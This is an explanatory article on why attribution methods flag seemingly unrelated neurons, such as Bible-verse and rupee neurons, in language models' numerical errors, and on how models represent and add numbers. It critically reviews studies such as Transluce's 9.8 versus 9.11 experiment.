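# Why unrelated features appear to influence numbers in language models: arithmetic, counting and attribution

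## What does it mean for an unrelated feature to influence a number?

Attribution methods score how much each internal part of a language model contributed to a given output. When the output is about numbers, some parts with high scores have labels about something else. In October 2024, the research organisation Transluce investigated why Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, answers that 9.11 is bigger than 9.8. Transluce's tool listed neurons with labels about Bible verses among the causes. A reader of *Introducing Transluce*, the organisation's launch announcement, commented that Llama counted no letter r in "berry" until the reader suppressed neurons with labels about Indian cities and currency.

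An unrelated feature is a unit whose label has no evident connection with the number the model is computing. The definition refers to the label because it is an open question whether the unit itself has anything to do with numbers.

### How a model reads a number

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. A number token is a digit, a group of digits or a number word. A fixed program called the tokenizer splits text into tokens, and model families split numbers differently. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026) reports that Qwen models and early versions of Llama use one token per digit, while newer Llama versions and OpenAI's latest open models have a separate token for every number of one, two or three digits.

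The Llama-3.1 tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) gives the example of 1000000, which becomes "100", "000" and "0". *IGC* (2025) reports that the tokenizer's three-digit tokens contain no other characters, so the decimal point splits 9.11 into "9", "." and "11", and 9.8 into "9", "." and "8". The model has to infer from context that this "11" means eleven hundredths, because the same token also appears in dates, prices, version numbers and chapter-and-verse references.

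The way a number is split into tokens can by itself cause errors, and no feature label would describe that cause. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, gave GPT-3.5 addition problems with numbers of seven to nine digits. Accuracy was 75.6% when digits were grouped from the left, as usual, and 97.8% when commas forced grouping from the right, which aligned the answer's tokens with those of the numbers being added. When the answer had more digits than either number, accuracy with grouping from the left fell to about 8%, and nearly all the wrong answers had a wrong fourth digit. Some newer models group from the right by default. The tokenizer in the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), for example, splits 1234567 into 1|234|567.

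Each token becomes a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. This vector starts the residual stream, the running vector at each text position that every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information from earlier positions to later ones, and a feed-forward block, or MLP, which works on each position separately. The MLP expands the vector into a wider hidden layer, applies a nonlinear function, and projects the result back into the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the residual stream into one raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely the model is to output it.

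A neuron is one coordinate of that hidden layer, and its activation is its value at a given position. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 14,336 neurons in each of 32 layers, or 458,752 in all.

### Features and their labels

Many neurons are harder to interpret because they are polysemantic, which means that they are active on several kinds of input with no evident connection. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

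One proposed cause is superposition, in which the model stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a direction in the space of activations that a method treats as one unit of meaning. So many directions cannot all be perpendicular, and features whose directions overlap interfere with each other. Suppose the directions for "Bible verse" and "large number" have length 1 and a dot product of 0.2. A "Bible verse" feature with activation 5 then adds 5 × 0.2 = 1 to the value a later layer reads along the "large number" direction, even if the text contains no large number.

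A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, trained to undo this mixing. It rewrites an activation vector x as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary,

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …,

where each d is a feature's direction, each f is that feature's activation, b is a constant, and nearly all the f's are zero on any one input. A transcoder has a similar dictionary but a different target. It takes the input of an MLP block and learns to reproduce the output, so that its features stand in for a step of the computation. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a version whose features can write to all later layers. When they put the largest one in place of the MLP blocks of an 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same on about half of the test prompts. A dictionary of this kind is an approximation, and a rough one.

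Neurons and dictionary features don't come with names. To produce Transluce's neuron labels, Choi, Huang and colleagues (*Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, 2024) ran the model over a large body of chats and web pages and kept the excerpts where each neuron's activation was most extreme. A language model then wrote 25 candidate descriptions from those excerpts. Another model, given only a description, tried to predict the neuron's activation on unseen excerpts, and the description that gave the best predictions became the label. On a sample of neurons that people also labelled by hand, the automatic labels scored 0.61 on average and the human labels 0.55, where 1 would be a perfect correlation between predicted and true activations.

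These labels describe extreme activations fairly well. But Choi and colleagues note that highly attributed neurons can have activations outside the top range, and that the labels might not describe the texts where this happens. This caveat is directly relevant to the Bible-verse neurons.

The procedure also leaves out what a unit does once it is active. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, distinguish a feature's encoder, which reads from the residual stream and determines whether the feature is active, from its decoder, which writes a direction back in and so raises or lowers the logits of particular tokens. The inputs that activate a feature need not match the tokens it promotes. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, give the example of a feature that is active on sentences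 about business competition and promotes words about war, presumably because of phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". They compared labels made from inputs with labels made from outputs for 100 SAE features. The two labels were similar for 41 features and had no clear relation for 13.

### Scoring and removing a unit

An attribution is a score for how much one unit contributed to a chosen output. The simplest formula in wide use is gradient times activation:

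attribution = a · ∂z/∂a

Here a is the unit's activation on the prompt, z is the output of interest, and ∂z/∂a is the rate at which z changes with a. The product of a and ∂z/∂a estimates z(a) − z(0), the current output minus the output with the unit set to zero, by assuming that z changes linearly with a. *From What to How* (2025) applies this formula to units inside CLIP, a model that matches images with text. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) uses a more general form, in which the activation changes by any amount δ and the estimate is δ times the gradient. Setting δ = −a gives the formula above with its sign reversed.

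A made-up network with two units shows how this works. The network completes "9.8 is ___ than 9.11" with "bigger" or "smaller". Unit u has the label "decimal places" and activation 2 on this prompt. Unit v has the label "Bible verses" and activation 3. The logits are

- bigger = 2u + v
- smaller = u + 2v

which come to 7 and 8, so the network outputs "smaller" and is wrong. The logit difference is the score for one token minus the score for its rival. Here it is (2u + v) − (u + 2v) = u − v = −1, and a negative value means a wrong answer. The gradient of this difference is 1 for u and −1 for v, so the attributions are 2 × 1 = 2 and 3 × (−1) = −3. The verse unit gets the larger score, and it pushes towards the error.

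Attribution depends heavily on the choice of output. Here, v raises the logits of both tokens, and raises the wrong one more. But on the logit of "bigger" alone, its attribution is 3 × 1 = +3, so it appears to help the correct answer. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) recommends the logit difference because it cancels whatever promotes both candidates equally.

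Researchers can also change a unit's activation and measure how the output changes. Ablation sets the activation to zero, or to its average over many texts. Activation patching replaces it with the unit's activation on another prompt. Suppose v has an average activation of 1, and an activation of 0.5 on the prompt "9.8 is ___ than 9.7".

| Intervention | u | v | "bigger" | "smaller" | Logit difference |
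|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 | 7 | 8 | −1 |
| Set v to zero | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 | +2 |
| Set v to its average | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 | +1 |
| Patch v from the other prompt | 2 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 3 | +1.5 |
| Set u to zero | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 | −3 |

All three changes to v correct the answer, but by different amounts, because each compares the original run with a different alternative. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) consider setting an activation to its average slightly more principled than setting it to zero, since zero has no special meaning. They generally prefer patching to either. In their example prompt, "The Colosseum is in", ablating a unit disturbs whatever it carries, which could be the landmark, the language, or the fact that the sentence is about a place. Patching in the value from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark and holds the rest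 fixed. For numbers, the equivalent is a pair of prompts that differ in one digit.

In the toy network, the attribution of v, −3, equals the true effect of removing it, −1 − 2 = −3, because the network is linear. Real models are nonlinear, and Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) warn in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* that the gradient estimate can be far from the measured effect. People still use the estimate because exact measurement takes a separate run for each unit on each prompt. For the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, that would mean 458,752 runs at a single text position, while one backward pass gives estimates for all of them.

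High activation by itself is a poor guide to a feature's influence. Liu and Deng set single SAE features to zero in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, on the prompt where each feature was most active. When a feature's written direction lined up with a coherent group of tokens, zeroing it moved the logit of the group's top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer. Zeroing features of matched size that were active at the same position but had no such group moved that logit by only 0.02 to 0.13.

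Attribution graphs also use gradient times activation. Each graph shows the features active on one prompt, with estimates of their effects on each other and on the output. In the graphs of Ameisen and colleagues, each arrow's value is the source feature's activation times a weight, and the weight is a gradient computed with the attention patterns and other nonlinear parts of the model held fixed. The graph describes a stand-in for the model, so Ameisen and colleagues checked it by perturbing features in the model itself, and found general agreement with some deviations. In a later review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from several laboratories also treat the graphs as sources of hypotheses that experiments must test.

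### Four explanations for a high score

When an unrelated feature gets a high attribution on a number, at least four different things could be going on.

1. The label is wrong or incomplete, and the feature does numerical work. A neuron might reach its highest activations on chapter-and-verse references and still, at lower activations, take part in handling any two numbers with a punctuation mark between them. The score is then right and the name misleads.

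2. The score reflects overlap between directions, or a fault of the dictionary. In the earlier example with a dot product of 0.2, removing the verse feature also removes 1 unit from the "large number" reading, whether or not verses have any role in the task. The dictionary may also have produced a feature that stands for nothing in particular. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, had three experts sort the 16,384 features of an SAE for Gemma-2-9B. The experts' sessions classed 45 to 51% as well explained and 43 to 46% as active on a jumble of texts with no coherent pattern. Failures of the label writer came to less than a tenth. Each expert inspected only about a hundred features closely and a classifier extended their judgements to the rest, so the exact shares are shaky, but all three sessions pointed to the dictionary as the main source of trouble.

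3. The score misstates the effect of removing the feature. The formula might give −3 where an actual ablation gives −0.2, or a positive number. The label could be perfect and the feature clean, and the claim of influence would still be false.

4. The unrelated concept does change the number. In the decimal case, the model would in some sense be treating 9.8 and 9.11 as verses, where 9:11 comes after 9:8, and this would tip its answer. Changing how biblical the context is, with the numbers held fixed, should then move the output.

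Several of these explanations can hold at once, because they concern different things: the name of a unit, the direction it stands for, the arithmetic of the score, and the behaviour of the model. A neuron can have both an incomplete label and an inflated score. Features can also overlap in the model itself, not only in the dictionary, and then a stray verse feature does shift the number even though the model has no use for verses in the task. The rupee neurons show how hard it can be to tell the explanations apart. The model was asked how many "rs" are in "berry", and "Rs" is the usual abbreviation for rupees. The neurons may carry the concept of Indian money into a spelling task, or they may respond to the letters "rs" wherever they occur and have a label that is too narrow. Suppressing them corrected the count, which is expected either way. An ablation can rule out a false score, but it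 cannot by itself choose among the other three explanations.

Writers use the word "spurious" for all four, which causes confusion. Choi and colleagues, for instance, write of steering a model by editing the neurons associated with a "spurious cue", which implies that the cue does affect the output. Applied to an attribution score, the same word can mean that there was no effect. The difference matters in practice because each problem needs a different fix. Kim and colleagues observe that retraining the dictionary can repair an incoherent feature, while better instructions to the label writer would not.

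## Do Bible-verse neurons make a model misjudge 9.8 and 9.11?

Transluce researchers listed the Bible-verse neurons, then switched them off and measured how often Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct compared decimals correctly. This makes the case the best-documented example of an unrelated feature that appears to influence a number. Meng, Huang and colleagues published the work in October 2024 as *Monitor: An AI-Driven Observability Interface*. Monitor lets a user question the model, look up the neurons involved in the answer, and strengthen or suppress them.

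### How the Bible verses came up

When the model answers wrongly, Monitor can rank its neurons by activation, scaled so that neurons with different ranges are comparable. It can also rank them by attribution to a chosen part of the answer, calculated as gradient times activation.

Both rankings are long, so the tool sorts the neurons by topic. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026), which applies Transluce's system to moral questions, describes how. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, shortens each neuron's label. A second OpenAI model converts the shortened labels into vectors, and an algorithm groups labels whose vectors point in similar directions. GPT-4o-mini then names each group and rates how similar its labels are in meaning on a scale from 1 to 7.

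All of these steps work on the labels. They group neurons with similar descriptions, whether or not those neurons have similar effects on the output. Forty neurons that activate most strongly on verse references, but respond mostly to something else at ordinary activation levels, would still form a cluster called "Bible verses".

For 9.8 and 9.11, the clusters included the September 11 attacks, gravity and Bible verses. Americans write the date of the attacks as 9/11, a falling object near the Earth's surface accelerates at about 9.8 metres per second squared, and many books of the Bible have a verse 9:11. Only the date and the verses could explain why a model would judge 9.11 to be larger than 9.8, because September 11 comes after September 8 and verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8. The gravity neurons show that a concept can be active on a number without having any bearing on the answer, since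 nothing about gravity puts 9.11 above 9.8.

### What happened when Transluce switched the neurons off

One wrong answer is weak evidence, so Meng and colleagues tested 1,280 decimal comparisons. They switched off 500 neurons at a time, choosing each set by the neurons' labels.

| Neurons switched off | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| Random neurons | 54 to 57% |
| Bible verses | 76% |
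| Combined set | 79% or 77% |

The write-up gives two figures for the combined set, 0.79 in its table and 77% in its text, but the discrepancy makes little difference. With 1,280 queries, chance alone moves an accuracy near 55% by a point or two, so the spread among the random sets is about what noise would produce. The 21-point gain from the Bible-verse set is far larger. The combined set did only slightly better than the Bible-verse set, and that difference could be noise.

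Switching off the neurons labeled as being about climbing had no clear effect. Climbing was a plausible cause of the error because American rock climbers grade a 5.11 route as harder than a 5.9. The result is therefore evidence against the idea that any concept in which 11 comes after 9 can mislead the model, and also against the idea that removing any 500 neurons with a common topic helps. It's weaker evidence if the climbing neurons were barely active on these questions, since switching off an inactive neuron changes nothing.

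The researchers had a topic in mind and removed neurons whose labels matched it, which was a good design choice. If they had picked the 500 neurons that pushed hardest towards wrong answers on the test questions, an improvement would have been almost guaranteed.

So the set as a whole does influence the model's answer, and a faulty attribution score can't be the full explanation. But an experiment on 500 neurons at once can't confirm the scores of individual neurons. Perhaps only a dozen of them affect the answer, and those might be the ones whose labels fit worst. Meng and colleagues could have learned more by splitting the set, for example into neurons that respond only to scripture and neurons that also respond to other pairs of numbers.

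### Transluce's own alternative explanations

Meng and colleagues did not insist that the model was thinking of scripture. They offered three other possibilities.

One idea was that too many concepts are active at once, so removing some reduces the noise. The random and climbing sets are evidence against the simplest version of this idea, but again only if those neurons were active.

Another explanation was that the neurons are polysemantic. Choi and colleagues directly support this in the companion write-up on neuron labels, where they report that experiments with Monitor found "bible" neurons that were active on texts with no biblical content. They suggest superposition as a possible cause. If the neurons in the decimal experiment are of this sort, the 21-point gain shows that those neurons affect the model's answers, but it is little evidence that associations with the Bible cause the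 error.

The last possibility was overfitting. Trying a handful of concepts on 1,280 queries would not produce a 21-point gain by luck, but it could select neurons whose removal helps on this type of question and hurts performance on others.

Later descriptions of the result were less careful. In *Scalably Understanding AI with AI*, the abstract of a 2024 NeurIPS talk, Steinhardt presents Monitor as a way to understand why language models often say that 9.8 is smaller than 9.11. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that removing neurons with a certain label made one model err less often, and it is still unclear why.

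### A preference for shorter numbers would give the same result

The three alternatives do not cover a further problem with the test. In all 1,280 queries, the larger number was the one with one digit after the decimal point, so a model that always chose the shorter number would have scored 100% without comparing values. Removing the Bible-verse neurons may have improved the model's comparison of decimals, or only made it favour short numbers. This objection and the one about random neurons below are based on analysis of the published design, not on experiments.

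Let D be the model's logit for the shorter number minus its logit for the longer one. In this test, the model is correct whenever D is positive. Suppose switching off the neurons creates such a preference by adding the same amount to D on every query. If D is normally distributed across queries, an accuracy of 55% corresponds to an average D of 0.13 standard deviations above zero, and 76% corresponds to 0.71. A constant increase of 0.58 standard deviations would therefore produce the whole gain.

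Bible-verse neurons could plausibly cause this error. When the model answers by naming a number, the answer begins with "9" and "." either way, followed by "8" or "11". A neuron that makes "11" more likely after "9" and a punctuation mark, simply because 9:11 and 9/11 are common strings, would favour the wrong answer. Removing it would improve the model's answers to these queries without improving its ability to compare decimals.

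A second set of queries, using pairs such as 9.3 and 9.47 where the longer number is larger, would separate the two possibilities. If removing the neurons repairs the comparison, accuracy on these pairs should be high afterwards. If it only adds a preference for short numbers, accuracy should fall. In the extreme case where the model's choice doesn't depend on which number is larger, accuracy on the second set would fall from 45% to 24%, and the average over both sets would stay at 50%. Pairs of equal length, such as 9.80 and 9.11, would also help, because a preference for short numbers would not favor either one.

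Some models do have answer habits of this kind. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked language models to compare a number in scientific notation with one in ordinary notation, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B almost always chose whichever number came second, so they scored 51% and 50%.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model in Transluce's experiment, scored 55% on the same task, which is close to chance. Yuchi and colleagues then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to predict which number was larger. The probe was right 95% of the time, so the activations contained information about the correct answer in most of the cases where the model got it wrong. This failure is different from the one with 9.8 and 9.11, because the models made no errors on pairs in the same notation, such as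 570 and 580. But it shows that a model can often answer wrongly even when its internal comparison is right, so an intervention could change the accuracy a great deal by acting only on the step from comparison to answer.

### Random neurons are a weak control

Meng and colleagues compared the Bible-verse set with 500 random neurons, and removing the random ones didn't change accuracy. This is unsurprising, because 500 neurons are about 0.1% of the model's total and most neurons do very little on any one question. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues at Transluce and Stanford (2026) found that about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce almost all of a Llama model's preference for the correct singular or plural verb. If comparing decimals is similar, a random set of 500 would contain, on average, about 0.2 neurons that matter for the task.

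The random sets therefore show only that the test is stable and that the model can lose a tenth of a percent of its neurons without harm. They leave open whether the gain depends on the neurons' link to the Bible. A stronger control would remove 500 neurons that are just as active on these questions and have just as much attribution, but are labeled as being about other things. If removing neurons for recipe quantities or football scores also raised accuracy to 76%, the gain wouldn't depend on the biblical label.

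Another option is to test for an effect that would be expected only if the label is right. When Arora and colleagues suppressed "Texas" neurons on a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model named the capital of a different state. A general disturbance would be unlikely to produce that result. The decimal experiment included no equivalent test. One such test could be to strengthen the verse neurons on pairs that the model gets right, and check whether it then makes the specific mistake of ranking the numbers as verses.

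### Does the error come from the prompt format?

Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, studied the same question in the same model but attributed the error to the format of the prompt. The model was always wrong when "Q:" came before the question and "A:" after it, and nearly always wrong in Llama's chat format. It was always right when the prompt was just the question followed by "Answer:".

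Sandoval then used activation patching to find where the model's processing of the two formats diverges. He took the output of the attention block in layer 10 from a run with the successful format and inserted it into a run with the "Q:" format. The model then answered correctly, and the reverse swap caused the error. Patching the attention block in layer 9 or layer 11 did not help, and patching whole layers made the model produce gibberish.

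An attention block has several heads that work in parallel, and layer 10 has 32. Sandoval reports that patching any eight even-numbered heads repaired the answer, that seven were never enough, and that odd-numbered heads never helped. He concludes that even-numbered heads handle numerical comparison.

The evidence for these claims is much weaker than it looks. Sandoval reports sample sizes of 1,000 and a confidence interval of 99.7 to 100% for the repair, but he ran the model with a fixed random seed and at temperature zero, where it always outputs the most likely token. Under these conditions, a thousand runs of one prompt provide little more evidence than a single run.

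The more relevant sample is the number of different decimal pairs, which was five.

| Pair | "Answer:" format | "Q:" format | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | Correct | Wrong | Worked |
| 8.7 and 8.12 | Correct | Correct | Not needed |
| 7.85 and 7.9 | Correct | Correct | Not needed |
| 3.4 and 3.25 | Correct | Correct | Not needed |
| 10.9 and 10.11 | Unclear | Wrong | Failed |

Only two of the five pairs showed the error, and the repair worked on one of them. Sandoval nevertheless says it works whenever the error appears, and gives a figure of 80%. The shorter decimal is also the larger in all five pairs, so this study, like Transluce's, cannot distinguish a model that compares the numbers correctly from one that picks the shorter decimal.

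Several other details do not add up:

- The main text lists the "Q:" format as one that always fails, while an appendix gives it as the format that always works.
- In a comparison of several models, each model ran ten times, yet the error rates include 95%, 85% and 25%. Ten runs can only give multiples of 10%.
- Sandoval describes testing every combination of even heads and every combination of odd heads, 50 times each. That comes to about 6.5 million runs, but he gives the total computing time as four to five hours.
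- To find the layer where the formats part ways, he tracks the probability of the token "9" as the start of the correct answer. The wrong answer, 9.11, also starts with "9".

The claim about even and odd heads is also implausible, because nothing in the architecture distinguishes even-numbered heads from odd-numbered ones and the numbering is largely arbitrary. I would need an independent replication before giving this result any weight.

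The dependence on format is a simpler claim, and anyone with the model can check it. If it holds, it limits what the Bible-verse account can explain. Both prompts contain the same digits, so "9.11" is as likely to evoke verses in one as in the other, and something else must determine whether this affects the answer. Sandoval also used Monitor's software to compare the activations of ten neurons on the "9.11" tokens in the successful format and the chat format, and they differed by only 0.06 to 0.12. He identifies these neurons by number, without labels, so we can't tell from the comparison how the verse neurons behaved.

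The two accounts could both be true. Attention could bring in information about the format, and MLP neurons could then use it to process 9.11 as a decimal or as something else. One could test this directly by applying the layer-10 patch and recording whether the verse neurons in later layers become less active or lose their effect on the answer.

In the earlier experiment, Transluce raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, which cut the error rate from 45% to 24%, a reduction of almost half. Sandoval's summary also incorrectly says that the error rate fell by 21%.

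### Does the error come from the tokens?

The simplest explanation is tokenization, which involves neither verses nor prompt formats. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, attributes the similar mistake of ranking 9.11 above 9.9 to tokenization. The two numbers share their first tokens and differ in the last, and the model compares "11" with "9" as if they were whole numbers.

This explains the direction of the error and fits the model's better record on whole numbers. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) argues that models represent numbers digit by digit, and reports that Llama 3 8B, a close relative, misjudged only 3 to 8% of pairs that differed in a single digit. But tokenization can't fully explain the error, because the tokens of 9.8 and 9.11 are the same in every prompt format, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered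 55% of Transluce's queries correctly even though all of them could lead to the same mistake.

The tokenization and Bible-verse explanations are also hard to distinguish using the model's answers. A model that reads 9.8 and 9.11 as verses compares 8 with 11, and so does a model that compares the last tokens, so both make the same errors. The verse neurons could even help compare last tokens, if they respond to any two numbers separated by a punctuation mark. Transluce's experiment would then have disrupted a general tendency to treat the digits after the point as a whole number, and Bible verses would be just one case where doing so is correct.

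### The rupee neurons

The "berry" comment under *Introducing Transluce* describes a similar fix. The commenter had been trying for some time to debug letter-counting errors with sparse autoencoders. In Monitor, suppressing the rupee and Indian-city clusters changed Llama's answer from zero to two, which is correct.

This is an anecdote about one word, and the commenter mentions no control neurons. The suppression may have made the model better at counting, or it may have made "two" a more likely answer to any letter-counting question. Asking about "carrier", which has three r's, and "apple", which has none, would have been a quick check. There is also a selection effect, because people who try a tool on several errors are more likely to post about the one it fixed.

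### Newer models rarely make this mistake

No independent group appears to have repeated the 1,280 comparisons with stronger controls. The error has also become rare in leading models. In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) tested eight leading models on numbers with up to 15 significant digits. Almost all of the models were perfect at finding the smallest or largest number in a list, sorting a list, and choosing the interval that contains a number.

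Informal checks of the decimal question give the same result. In Opper's poll *「9.8は9.11より小さい」は正しいですか?*, which asks whether 9.8 is smaller than 9.11, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 answered correctly. In another Opper poll, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3 all correctly said that 9.11 is not bigger than 9.9. Each poll is a single question, so they show only that these models no longer get the famous example wrong.

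Some models have made the opposite mistake and treated version numbers as decimals. The testing site 16x Eval asked which version is bigger, 9.9 or 9.11. For software versions the answer is 9.11, but Gemini 2.5 Pro chose 9.9 and explained its choice with decimal arithmetic. Claude Sonnet 4 chose 9.11, but its explanation also confused the version number with a decimal. Errors in both directions make it more plausible that Llama's error came from treating 9.11 as the wrong kind of number, but they leave open whether the neurons responsible had anything to do with the Bible.

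## How do language models represent numbers and add them?

To judge whether a neuron is unrelated to a number, we need to know what the neurons that handle numbers look like. Most of the evidence comes from sums of whole numbers in open models with 6 to 9 billion parameters. Researchers disagree about how these models add, although their accounts overlap more than the different names for them suggest.

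### Digits on circles

A language model's errors in addition suggest that it represents numbers digit by digit. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva tested Llama 3 8B on 5,000 sums of seven numbers each. Most wrong answers differed from the correct one by an exact multiple of 10 or 100, such as 823 or 633 instead of 833. If the model stored a number as a quantity along a line, noise would mostly cause near misses, such as 831 or 834. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit, often not the last. This is surprising because Llama 3's multi-digit tokens don't separate the digits.

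Levy and Geva then trained probes to read each digit t from the model's activations as a point on a circle,

(cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10)),

which puts the ten digits 36 degrees apart, with 9 next to 0. Averaged over all but the earliest layers, the probes recovered every digit correctly for 91% of unseen numbers in Llama 3 8B. In Mistral 7B, which has a separate token for each digit, the figure was 92%. Probes for digits in other bases mostly scored below 20%, except for base 5, and probes for the whole value at once were right about 1% of the time or less. The base-10 probes even worked on number words from "zero" to "fifty", with 69% accuracy in the best layer, though they had been trained only on numerals.

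A probe can find information that the model never uses. To test whether the model uses the circles, Levy and Geva gave it prompts like "375 + 0 =" and moved its representation of one digit to the opposite side of that digit's circle. This adds 5 to the digit, wrapping around after 9, so changing the 7 in 375 should produce 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10 to 15% of cases and came close in about half. Similar edits along a straight line worked in less than 1%. The circles therefore affect the output but don't fully account for it, and the edit was unnaturally strong, scaled up by a factor of 19. Levy and Geva suggest that the model may hold several redundant representations of the same number.

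In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models process digits separately when they add. They selected neurons whose activations varied with the sum in one column, such as 7 + 1 in the units, and copied those activations from one addition prompt to another. For example, 347 + 231 is 578 and 261 + 512 is 773. Copying the activations of the units neurons from the second prompt to the first should change the answer from 578 to 573.

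In Llama 3 8B, this changed the intended digit and no others in 51% of cases for the units, 33% for the tens and 69% for the hundreds. In the 70-billion-parameter version, it worked in 15 to 34% of cases. These figures are for the best of several selection thresholds, on sums with no carrying, so they somewhat overstate how often this works. The groups were also large, and together contained on average about 60% of the neurons in each layer that Baeumel and colleagues examined in Llama 3 8B.

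### Addition by rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose that models put the whole number on several circles at once. Each circle has a period T, which is how far one must count to get back to the same point. A circle of period 2 separates odd from even, and a circle of period 10 gives the last digit. The formula also includes a straight line for size. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, so they call the whole structure a generalized helix. For a number a, the residual stream is approximately

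h(a) ≈ C · B(a)

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

where C is a matrix fitted to the model's activations. Each column of C is the direction in which the model writes one of the nine terms.

With numbers in this form, a model can add by adding angles, much as one adds hours on a clock face. On a circle of period T, the number a is at an angle of 360a/T degrees. For 27 + 35:

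| Period | Angle of 27 | Angle of 35 | Total, less full turns | What it gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 180° | 0° | The sum is even |
| 5 | 144° | 0° | 144° | It leaves 2 when divided by 5 |
| 10 | 252° | 180° | 72° | Its last digit is 2 |
| 100 | 97.2° | 126° | 223.2° | It is about 62 |

The model then has to turn these angles into logits. A simple made-up rule is to give each candidate answer one score per circle, equal to the cosine of the angle between the candidate's position and the total:

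| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 63 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.998 | 1.12 |
| 67 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 72 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |

The numbers 62 and 63 are almost at the same point on the circle of period 100, but the smaller circles separate them clearly. Because 52, 62 and 72 share the same point on each smaller circle, 52 and 72 are the wrong answers closest to 62 in this representation. The errors of GPT-J, an older open model, fit this pattern: when it answered a sum with a wrong number, it was off by exactly 10 in more than 70% of cases. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that answers 10 too low were not especially common on sums that needed a carry, which suggests that a failure to carry doesn't explain these errors. They think the model goes wrong when it converts the sum into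 logits.

Their main evidence is a patching experiment. They ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced the activation at that number's position. Inserting the true activation for the right number raised the correct answer's logit by 8.34 in the best layer, while the helix formula's approximation raised it by 7.21. A summary using the nine directions in which the activations vary most gave 6.13, and a polynomial gave 3.09. So the formula captures most of what the model needs for addition. It did worse than the nine-direction summary on multiplication by 1.5, whole-number division by 5 and a simple equation, so models may represent numbers in other ways too.

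In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 copy both numbers to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into logits. The rotation itself is the missing step. A model could use the identity

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate this calculation. The helix for the sum also fitted Llama-3.1-8B less well than GPT-J, and they consider it likely that Llama uses a modified method.

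The idea of adding by rotation came from small models trained only on modular arithmetic, in which sums wrap around after a fixed number. Researchers could fully reverse-engineer these models. For example, *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) reports that five periodic components of the MLP's activations are both necessary and sufficient to preserve such a model's solution.

Periodic codes are also common in large models. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) describes wave-like codes in six language models reading ordinary sentences. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, saw the pattern in most of the models they examined, but not in OLMo 2 32B. Tokenization seems to be one cause. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, trained models on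 addition from scratch. When an answer took several tokens, each token was a sum that wrapped around at 1,000, and the models learned circular representations. With single-token answers, whether they did so depended on the training algorithm.

### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, argue that models do arithmetic with many neurons that each respond to a simple pattern in the numbers and slightly raise the logits of answers that fit, rather than with a single method. On "226 − 68 =", one neuron in layer 24 of Llama 3 8B is active because the result lies between 150 and 180. Other neurons might respond to an even first number, or to a result with a certain remainder. None of these neurons singles out 158, but more of them raise its logit than that of any other answer.

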